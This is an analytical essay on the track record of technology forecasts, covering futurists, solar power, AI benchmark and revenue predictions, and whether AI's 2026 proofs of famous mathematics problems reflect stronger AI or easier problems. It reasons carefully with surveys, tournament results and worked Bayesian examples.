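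The figures for Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein come from a project that Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned from the firm Arb Research. Arb searched about a third of the three science-fiction writers' non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. The table's lenient figures, from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected cars to be hovering a foot or two above the road.

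Karnofsky thinks these results are respectable for writers who put little effort into forecasting. Stricter graders judge futurists much more harshly. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil have credited him with 86% accuracy, but only 4 of the 59 predictions on a list they cited came true when read literally. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", based on reviews that gave credit for "weakly true" predictions. Even in those reviews, his false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

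### Forecasts that went against expert opinion

Arb's data also give a rough estimate of how often implausible technologies arrive. Arb's scorers rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. Of the clear-cut predictions they rated as above the trend, oddly detailed or unsupported by any trend, 25 out of 62 (40%) came true, which is close to the 44% for all clear-cut predictions.

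A forecaster shouldn't adopt 40% as her prior for every strange proposal. The scorers already knew the results when they judged, decades later, how surprising each prediction had been, and many of the predictions concerned society as well as technology. The rate also depended heavily on the writer, so a proposal's source can matter more than how odd it sounds. Clarke got 14 of his 24 unconventional predictions right, and Heinlein got one of 17.

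These audits also miss the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious limitation because they think failing to foresee a weapon is as bad as predicting one that never comes.

The Japanese surveys fill part of this gap because they included developments that the experts expected only in the distant future. Assessors looked back after twenty years and found that between 20% and 30% of the developments expected to take longer than that had already arrived, at least in part. In the fifth survey, the experts expected 46 developments in the life sciences to arrive after 2010, and 29 of them had at least partly arrived by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two of the developments expected after 2010 had even partly arrived by then.

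Cloning is the clearest case. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the survey's experts expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. Yokoo notes that because the method looks for a consensus, it can obscure the views of the few people who see a breakthrough coming. In the same surveys, experts were repeatedly too optimistic about preventing the spread of cancer. In 1977 they expected a method by 1993, and by the ninth survey, in 2009, the expected date had moved to 2023. So an expert who responded to Dolly by moving all her medical forecasts earlier would have made her cancer forecast worse.

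### Solar power

Solar power is the best-documented case of forecasters repeatedly underestimating how fast a technology's cost would fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The actual rate was 15%, which cut the cost by 80% over the ten years, compared with 23% at a rate of 2.6% and 46% at 6%.

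The projections behind those 2,905 errors came from a much smaller number of computer models of energy and the economy. These models shared many assumptions, so the errors are not independent pieces of evidence. Some modellers set a minimum for the cost, and the real cost later fell below it. Many also limited how fast solar power could spread.

Assumptions of slow adoption and high cost reinforce each other and keep a forecast low. The cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern called Wright's law. For solar panels, that percentage has historically been about 20%. A modeller who expects one doubling will therefore forecast a 20% fall in cost, while one who expects four will forecast a 59% fall. If she assumes that solar power will spread slowly, her forecast of its cost stays high, which then seems to justify the slow spread.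 The world's solar capacity actually doubled more than four times between 2010 and 2020.

Way and colleagues found that extending past trends would have worked much better. This doesn't justify optimism about every technology. Forecasters using the same method would not have predicted cheap nuclear power, because the cost of nuclear plants had not been falling.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, similarly underestimated how much solar power countries would install. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts, and the agency's outlook showed 244 gigawatts in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. According to a 2024 article in *The Economist*, even the campaign group Greenpeace's forecast of 921 gigawatts for 2030 was too low, since the world had 1,419 by the end of 2023.

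The agency started each year's outlook from the latest amount of solar power, but typically still assumed that yearly installations would level off or grow slowly. That assumption had made the previous outlook too low. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she raises her estimate for a technology each time it advances but always expects the advances to stop there.

The IEA replies that its long-term scenarios are not predictions. Its main scenario in those years showed what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already adopted or announced, so a new Chinese subsidy wouldn't prove it wrong. This is a fair answer to someone who compares a single scenario with the outcome. But governments kept adding support for solar power, so anyone who used the scenario as a forecast should have expected it to be too low on average. The defence also doesn't apply to the cost of panels,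 which fell faster than the agency assumed. And because the agency didn't call the scenarios forecasts, it had less reason to check them against outcomes and notice that they kept coming out too low.

The agency does forecast new renewable capacity, most of which is now solar, in a separate yearly report. In 2022 it raised its five-year forecast for new capacity by almost 30%, its largest increase ever, and in 2023 it raised it by another 33%. Two large increases in a row suggest that it was still updating too slowly. But in 2025 it cut its forecast for the years to 2030 by about 5%, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China.

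## Have forecasters of AI mostly erred in one direction?

Since 2021, AI systems have usually scored higher than forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, programming and exam knowledge, and superforecasters have tended to be further off than specialists in AI. On other subjects, forecasters have erred in both directions. They underestimated how much money AI companies would earn but overestimated how much Americans would worry about AI, and several prominent people in the field promised changes to working life that did not arrive on time.

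Most scored forecasts of AI concern benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark score is harder to dispute than a claim such as that AI can translate as well as a person. But a system with a high score may still be of little use at work.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on it. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level.

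For June 2022, the forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* reports actual scores of 50.3% and 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Scores on a video-recognition benchmark also rose somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was slower than forecast only on a benchmark of images altered to fool the system.

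The forecasters had some excuses. The 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, came out on the day the forecasts were due, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Eli Lifland, a contestant, thought the MATH score would probably have beaten his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a separate forecast without the limit, and the June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

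Steinhardt had thought Hypermind's forecasts for MATH were too optimistic, so he would have done worse. He then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports how they did. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, which shows no obvious lean in either direction. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a site where thousands of volunteers make predictions, did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. A reader asked whether their average still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated, which would make the second miss partly a repeat of the first.

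### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has asked researchers since 2016 when AI will reach various milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the first two surveys with what had happened by June 2023. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 had placed six milestones too early and six too late. They correctly predicted 2023 as the year AI would write a good high-school history essay.

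That balance is made up of errors in opposite directions, so a researcher who looked only at AI progress as a whole would have seen no need for a correction. AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI had progressed more slowly than the 2016 group expected at games and robotics, and faster at language and programming.

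AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the new group expected and none later. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because the earliest date they gave for any milestone was 2024. In June 2023, no milestone could yet be late, and any that AI had already reached counted as an underestimate of its progress.

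Eight of the nine milestones fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. Some had already happened when the survey began. For example, AI beat professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of a date. Between 2016 and 2022, their typical date for a milestone moved three years later, about half the shift expected if they had kept giving the same number of years. If people always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, they will be right in one survey and wrong in the next, even though their forecasting skill hasn't changed.

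The researchers also said when they thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI, which AI Impacts described in two ways.

| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The figures for the last two surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The date in the first column moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, which suggests that ChatGPT and its successors surprised many researchers. It doesn't show that the earlier survey's forecast was wrong, because neither event has happened. The shift is also small compared with the effect of wording, since the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing but their dates differ by about 70 years in the 2023 survey. Part of the change may reflect who answered, because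 AI Impacts notes that it drew the 2023 group from six leading venues for AI research, up from two.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful comparison of generalists with specialists comes from a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, failed to persuade one another. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they went through four stages of forecasting and debate. They earned rewards for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

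By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute published the scores in its newsletter as *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to four AI results that came about, and the likelihood ratio between the groups.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
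| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average the superforecasters had given these results 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected least.

The Olympiad is the most striking case, but we can conclude little from it. Someone who began with even odds on which group was the better guide to AI should move to 79% for the specialists after AI won gold. If no system had won by the deadline, the likelihood ratio would have favoured the superforecasters by only 97.7/91.4, or 1.07. One success on a question like this therefore outweighs about 20 failures, so the comparison depends heavily on which questions the organisers happened to ask. The ratio also only compares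 the two groups with each other, and a forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten the specialists by nearly six to one.

Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in favor of the specialists, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent. They weren't, because all four depended on how quickly large language models improved. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, the four results carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the combined ratio falls to roughly 5 to 1.

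The superforecasters' low forecasts for MATH also reflect one specific miss, which Steinhardt identifies as their failure to predict Minerva. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, although Minerva reached 50% around the time the tournament began. Steinhardt allows that some may have run out of time, but thinks the low forecasts still show miscalibrated intuitions. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress, but the group's forecasts were still too low.

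Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

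On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The specialists forecast more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may be due as much to a general expectation of progress as to knowledge of the subject.

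The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about human extinction and other catastrophes. It found correlations close to zero.

Many of the tournament's forecasts for 2030 are still open. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of that year to cost about $100–180 million. Cotra and Piper argued in 2023 that this was far too low and that a run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader of the full report, the specialists' initial forecasts were much higher, but they lowered them after discussion.

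### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored some of its early forecasts along with his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI researchers were closer but still too low.

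One of the largest errors was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Todd expected AI to score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% by September 2026.

The panel's experts also forecast far too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems at the time, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them. The benchmark's problems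 change, which may be why Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%.

Most panellists expected the time horizon of AI systems, the length of task they complete at a stated success rate, to reach three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. It got there in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. (Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

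Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how low scores grow. A system that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, so a comparable gain from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better after that.

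Forecasters erred most on famous open problems in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. In the next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, conducted in December 2024, the median date for such a solution was about 2054, Todd reports. The expected wait had grown to about 30 years despite a year of progress. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

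Other groups' forecasts missed by less. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The median answer to a 2024 Metaculus question about when AI would settle one without human help was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd, who gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, calls his estimate woefully off. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

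Some people also underestimated how soon AI would become good at forecasting. In a podcast that the institute discusses in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably caught up by July 2026 on a benchmark of questions about future events. Cowen was right, although his forecast sounded less cautious.

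### Forecasts that were close or too high

Low forecasts have often been correct. In November 2024, Metaculus users answering a question by clearthis and Caracoa gave a 1% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem before July 2025, and it didn't. The apparent solution to one of them came 14 months after that deadline. This forecast and the one about 2054 concern the same achievement, so scoring only the one about 2054 would wrongly suggest that forecasters never expect enough progress.

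Earlier results from Metaculus show no clear bias. *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay written for the site in 2022, started from a list of tasks that an OpenAI researcher said AI had recently mastered. The essay finds that AI had clearly surprised the site's users at the video game StarCraft and at programming, and partly at making images. It had not surprised them at poker, protein folding or a test of understanding ambiguous sentences. A list made up of successes would be expected to contain more surprises than that. Users had also expected AI to master another game, Montezuma's Revenge, by a date two and a half years before the essay, and it still had not. The essay's author warns that nobody had defined "surprise" in advance, so the tally is informal.

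Metaculus users have also overreacted. According to Alexander, they originally expected a fairly modest form of general AI in 2055. They moved the date up to 2033 after GPT-3, then about 15 years later with little reason, and then earlier again in April 2022. Their forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI beat a simple base-rate formula, but by a smaller margin than their forecasts on other subjects. AI may be harder to predict, or the site may just ask harder questions about it.

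The best evidence against a general bias comes from the website AI Digest's 2025 survey of 421 forecasters, whose answers Epoch AI reviewed. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. It was 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. It was seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software faults.

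They also judged their uncertainty fairly well. Many gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Averaged over the seven questions that asked for a number, 77% of those ranges contained it. The lowest share was 58%, on the question about revenue.

These forecasters were unusual, since they mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast on FrontierMath was also accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Even so, the group did much better than Todd, whose August 2025 forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than theirs for the end of 2025.

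Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters. She had heard that people underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate its usefulness, but her own errors mostly ran the other way. Reviewing her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before o3. She was too low on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised total of about $17 billion by December 2025, when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

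The forecasters as a group were also far too low on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at around $6.4 billion. The forecasters' median of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow about 3.4-fold, which from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the error, and the rest came from underestimating how fast the companies would grow.

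Prominent optimists have a poor record on deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. It judges four of them to have failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.
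- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, the result to which superforecasters had given 2.3%.

A list of loud predictions will contain many exaggerated ones, so we can infer little about optimists in general from four failures out of five. Some of the verdicts also depend on the grading rule. The site marked Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which refutes his advice about training but not his claim about what AI could do. Todd finds that company leaders have recently been only slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months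 have tended to take six to 18. He also finds that events have moved 70–90% as fast as described in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme when it appeared in 2025.

Benchmarks can make AI look closer to doing a job than it is. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, with little going on at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A system that beats a human expert on such tasks may still be unable to run a research project. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on national output or employment by 2026, and he thinks they were right.

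### Errors by type of question

The table groups some of these forecasts by subject.

| Forecast | Made | Group | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks** | | | | |
| MATH, June 2022 | 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | 57% | 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest forecasters | 88% | 80.9% |
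| Cybench, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest forecasters | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | August 2025 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | Late 2025 | Panel experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| **Mathematical achievements** | | | | |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% | Happened |
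| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2022 | Specialists | 8.6% | Happened |
| Millennium problem before July 2025 | November 2024 | Metaculus users | 1% | Did not happen |
| Famous open problem solved | December 2024 | AI researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| **Revenue (annualised)** | | | | |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest forecasters | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
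| Largest AI company, September 2026 | 2025 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| **Work and public opinion** | | | | |
| AI better than radiologists | 2016 | Hinton | By 2021 | Number of US radiologists still rising |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest forecasters | 2% | 0.6% |

The direction of error in benchmark forecasts has depended on who was forecasting and what they had just seen. Generalists' forecasts have been too low in almost every comparison since 2021. People who follow AI closely also guessed too low in 2021, but after seeing the first jump, several of them extended the new trend and came close or guessed slightly too high. The largest errors came when an unexpected model or method, such as Minerva or o3, arrived between the forecast and its deadline.

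Forecasts of mathematical achievements have been the most one-sided, at least the long-range ones. Revenue forecasts have also been too low in nearly every case, even among people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years. The only likely exception in Todd's review is his own median forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high.

Enthusiasts' forecasts about jobs and public opinion lean the other way. Epoch AI suggests that the people who overestimated public concern made a mistake common among technologists, that of thinking their technology matters more to everyone else than it does. Robotics has also disappointed forecasters. The researchers in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but in 2023 Alexander was still waiting for one.

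Many of these errors share a cause, so they amount to far fewer independent mistakes than their number suggests. The misses on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all came from underestimating how much language models would improve with more computing power and better training, and the misses on FrontierMath and the Millennium problems largely repeat that mistake. Minerva alone accounts for Hypermind's error on MATH in 2022 and for much of the superforecasters' first error in the tournament. The revenue errors mostly concern the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cotra and the other AI Digest forecasters worked from the same outdated figure. Hinton and Altman made a different mistake. They assumed that employers would replace workers or hire machines as soon as the machines could do the task.

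Errors in forecasting benchmarks and revenue are at least partly separate, since Cotra made them in opposite directions in the same year. A forecaster who treats each benchmark score she mispredicts as a new surprise will therefore count one large mistake about language models many times, and may still not know how to correct her forecasts of revenue, robots or jobs.

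## Does a surprising result show a stronger technology or an easier problem?

A surprising result is usually evidence of both a stronger technology and an easier problem. When AI solved famous mathematics problems in 2026, years before most forecasters expected, people had reason to think both that AI was stronger and that the problems were easier than they had believed. To estimate how much each explained the surprise, they needed evidence mainly about one of the two, such as how earlier AI systems had done on the same problems.

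### Forecasts of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that certain inputs at which a function equals zero all lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to any given number stays very close to what a simple random process would produce. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved this with Claude, the company's AI model. His proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

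Days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus was that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recounts that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that. The Metaculus figure overstates how wrong the site's users were, because many of them don't keep revising their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the estimate was still in the 2040s in July. He assumes that users really expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

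A forecaster's central date also doesn't show how unlikely she thought an early proof was. If she had spread half her probability evenly over the nine years to 2035, she would have given each year between 5% and 6%. Superforecasters answered a question that is easier to score. After AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

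Claude itself did much worse, giving a proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and calling any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone was asking, since the question suggested that a proof might already exist. Alpöge dates his proof to 16 November, so any forecasts from the last four days before the announcement were made after he had found it.

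In October OpenAI had published an AI proof of a weaker version, which shows that the zeros lie within a certain distance of Riemann's line. The mathematician Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Anyone who had taken that result into account had less reason to be surprised in November. Scott Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that someone asked him, the night before Alpöge's announcement, whether AI would need several more years to prove the full hypothesis. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

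### Four possible cases

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the latest AI is strong and, separately, a 20% chance that a famous problem is easier than its reputation suggests. That gives four cases.

| Case | Probability beforehand | Chance of a proof this year | Probability after a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI, easy problem | 4% | 60% | 25% |
| Strong AI, hard problem | 16% | 20% | 34% |
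| Weak AI, easy problem | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| Weak AI, hard problem | 64% | 1% | 7% |

She puts the probability of a proof at about 9%. If one arrives, her probability that the AI is strong and her probability that the problem was easy both rise from 20% to 59%, so she doesn't have to choose between the two explanations.

Suppose she learns from another source that the problem was easy. Only the two "easy problem" cases remain, and the odds of strong to weak AI are 3:4. Her probability that the AI is strong falls from 59% to 43%. Statisticians call this "explaining away", because one cause accounts for part of the evidence that had pointed to the other. If she learned instead that the problem was hard, her probability that the AI is strong would rise to 83%.

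Even after she learns that the problem was easy, her probability that the AI is strong is 43%, more than twice her original 20%. In this example, a strong AI is three times as likely as a weak one to solve an easy problem, so solving it is still evidence that the AI is strong. It would be no evidence only if a weak AI was just as likely to succeed, which is what a sceptic assumes when she says "the problem must have been easy" and leaves her view of AI unchanged.

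### What else changed before the proof

The best evidence of a technology's strength comes from earlier attempts at the same problem. Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reports that in August 2026 Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, although it made progress on a related problem. OpenAI's Astra model also failed on the Millennium problems that were then open. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought more computing power might change that. The hypothesis was therefore not so easy that any good AI could prove it.

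The AI changed over the next three months, but other AI work also made the problem easier. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, which gave him and Claude a starting point that nobody had in August. Alpöge also contributed a good deal himself. In his account, which Mowshowitz quotes, he was combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right place before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The four-case example leaves out the person using the AI, so some of the success it attributes to a strong AI may be due to Alpöge's skill as a mathematician.

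Some evidence also suggests that the problem was easier than people thought. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI, and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that about half of notable conjectures are proved within 100 years, which implies a chance of about 0.7% in any one year. If Masullo's proof is right, his succeeding alone at almost the same time as AI would be quite a coincidence, unless mathematicians already had most of the tools they needed. But his 940-page draft is unfinished, and he says it has a number of problems, so for now it is only weak evidence that the problem was easier.

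### If the problem was easier, what else might be?

Häggström, a mathematician who worries about advanced AI, describes an exchange in which someone suggested that if AI solved a problem sooner than expected, perhaps the problem was easier than expected. Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of AI, conceded the point but replied that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might be too.

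Soares is right that learning a problem was easier than expected isn't automatically reassuring. A forecaster who lowers her estimate of a problem's difficulty has found an error in her judgement, and she should check where else she made it. How many of her other estimates it affects depends on why she thought the problem was hard.

People mostly judge an open problem's difficulty by how long mathematicians have failed to solve it. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch describes his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. In 2006 he expected a proof within five years, in 2016 he expected one within ten, and in January 2026 he expected it to take ten to twenty more. The proof came seven months later. His growing estimates were reasonable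 after two decades of human failure, but that failure was much weaker evidence of how long AI would take. If people judge the difficulty of AI research in the same way, Soares's argument is strong.

It has less force if only this problem was easier than expected. Alpöge says his proof descends from an argument the mathematician Stepanov used to settle an analogous problem in a different setting. Perhaps number theorists had missed a way to adapt it. An overlooked connection in number theory would be little evidence that researchers have overlooked similar connections in the design of AI. A single proof can't show which account is right, but a long series of unrelated problems solved earlier than expected would suggest that people misjudge difficulty in general, or that AI has become much stronger.

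### Problems named in advance

A famous result is weaker evidence of a technology's strength if someone picked it afterwards from many attempts. AI companies can try thousands of problems and announce the ones they solve, which will tend to be the easier ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it for decades as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. He says it was reasonable to ask whether earlier results only showed AI solving the famous problems that happened to be easy.

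In the four-case example, if the forecaster names one problem and the AI solves it, her probability that the AI is strong rises from 20% to 59%. Suppose instead that the AI tries ten such problems and she hears only that it solved at least one. A weak AI would do that 39% of the time and a strong one 96% of the time, so her probability rises only to 38%. If it tries a hundred, even a weak AI would almost certainly solve at least one, so her probability stays at about 20%.

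People did name the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also mentions the hypothesis, but as a task someone might give a dangerous AI, not as a test of whether AI had become dangerous.

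Memory is unreliable here too. Häggström had planned to cite a 2019 post by Scott Alexander as another early mention, but when he checked, its example was P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, which AI hasn't solved. If the forecaster counts it as a second named problem that AI tried and failed to solve, her probability that the AI is strong falls from 59% to 52%. Leaving out one named problem makes only a small difference, but leaving out many would bring back the selection that naming problems in advance is supposed to prevent.

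Naming a problem in advance as a warning sign also doesn't show that the problem was hard. People chose the Riemann hypothesis because they believed it was extremely difficult, and that is one of the beliefs the proof calls into question.

### The most-discussed open problems

A long list of problems, chosen without regard to what AI can solve, gives a better test than any single result. For *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then checked how many had been settled. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were settled in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most settled in a single year was four. At the historical rate that AI Impacts estimated, fewer than one in a hundred would have been settled in six months.

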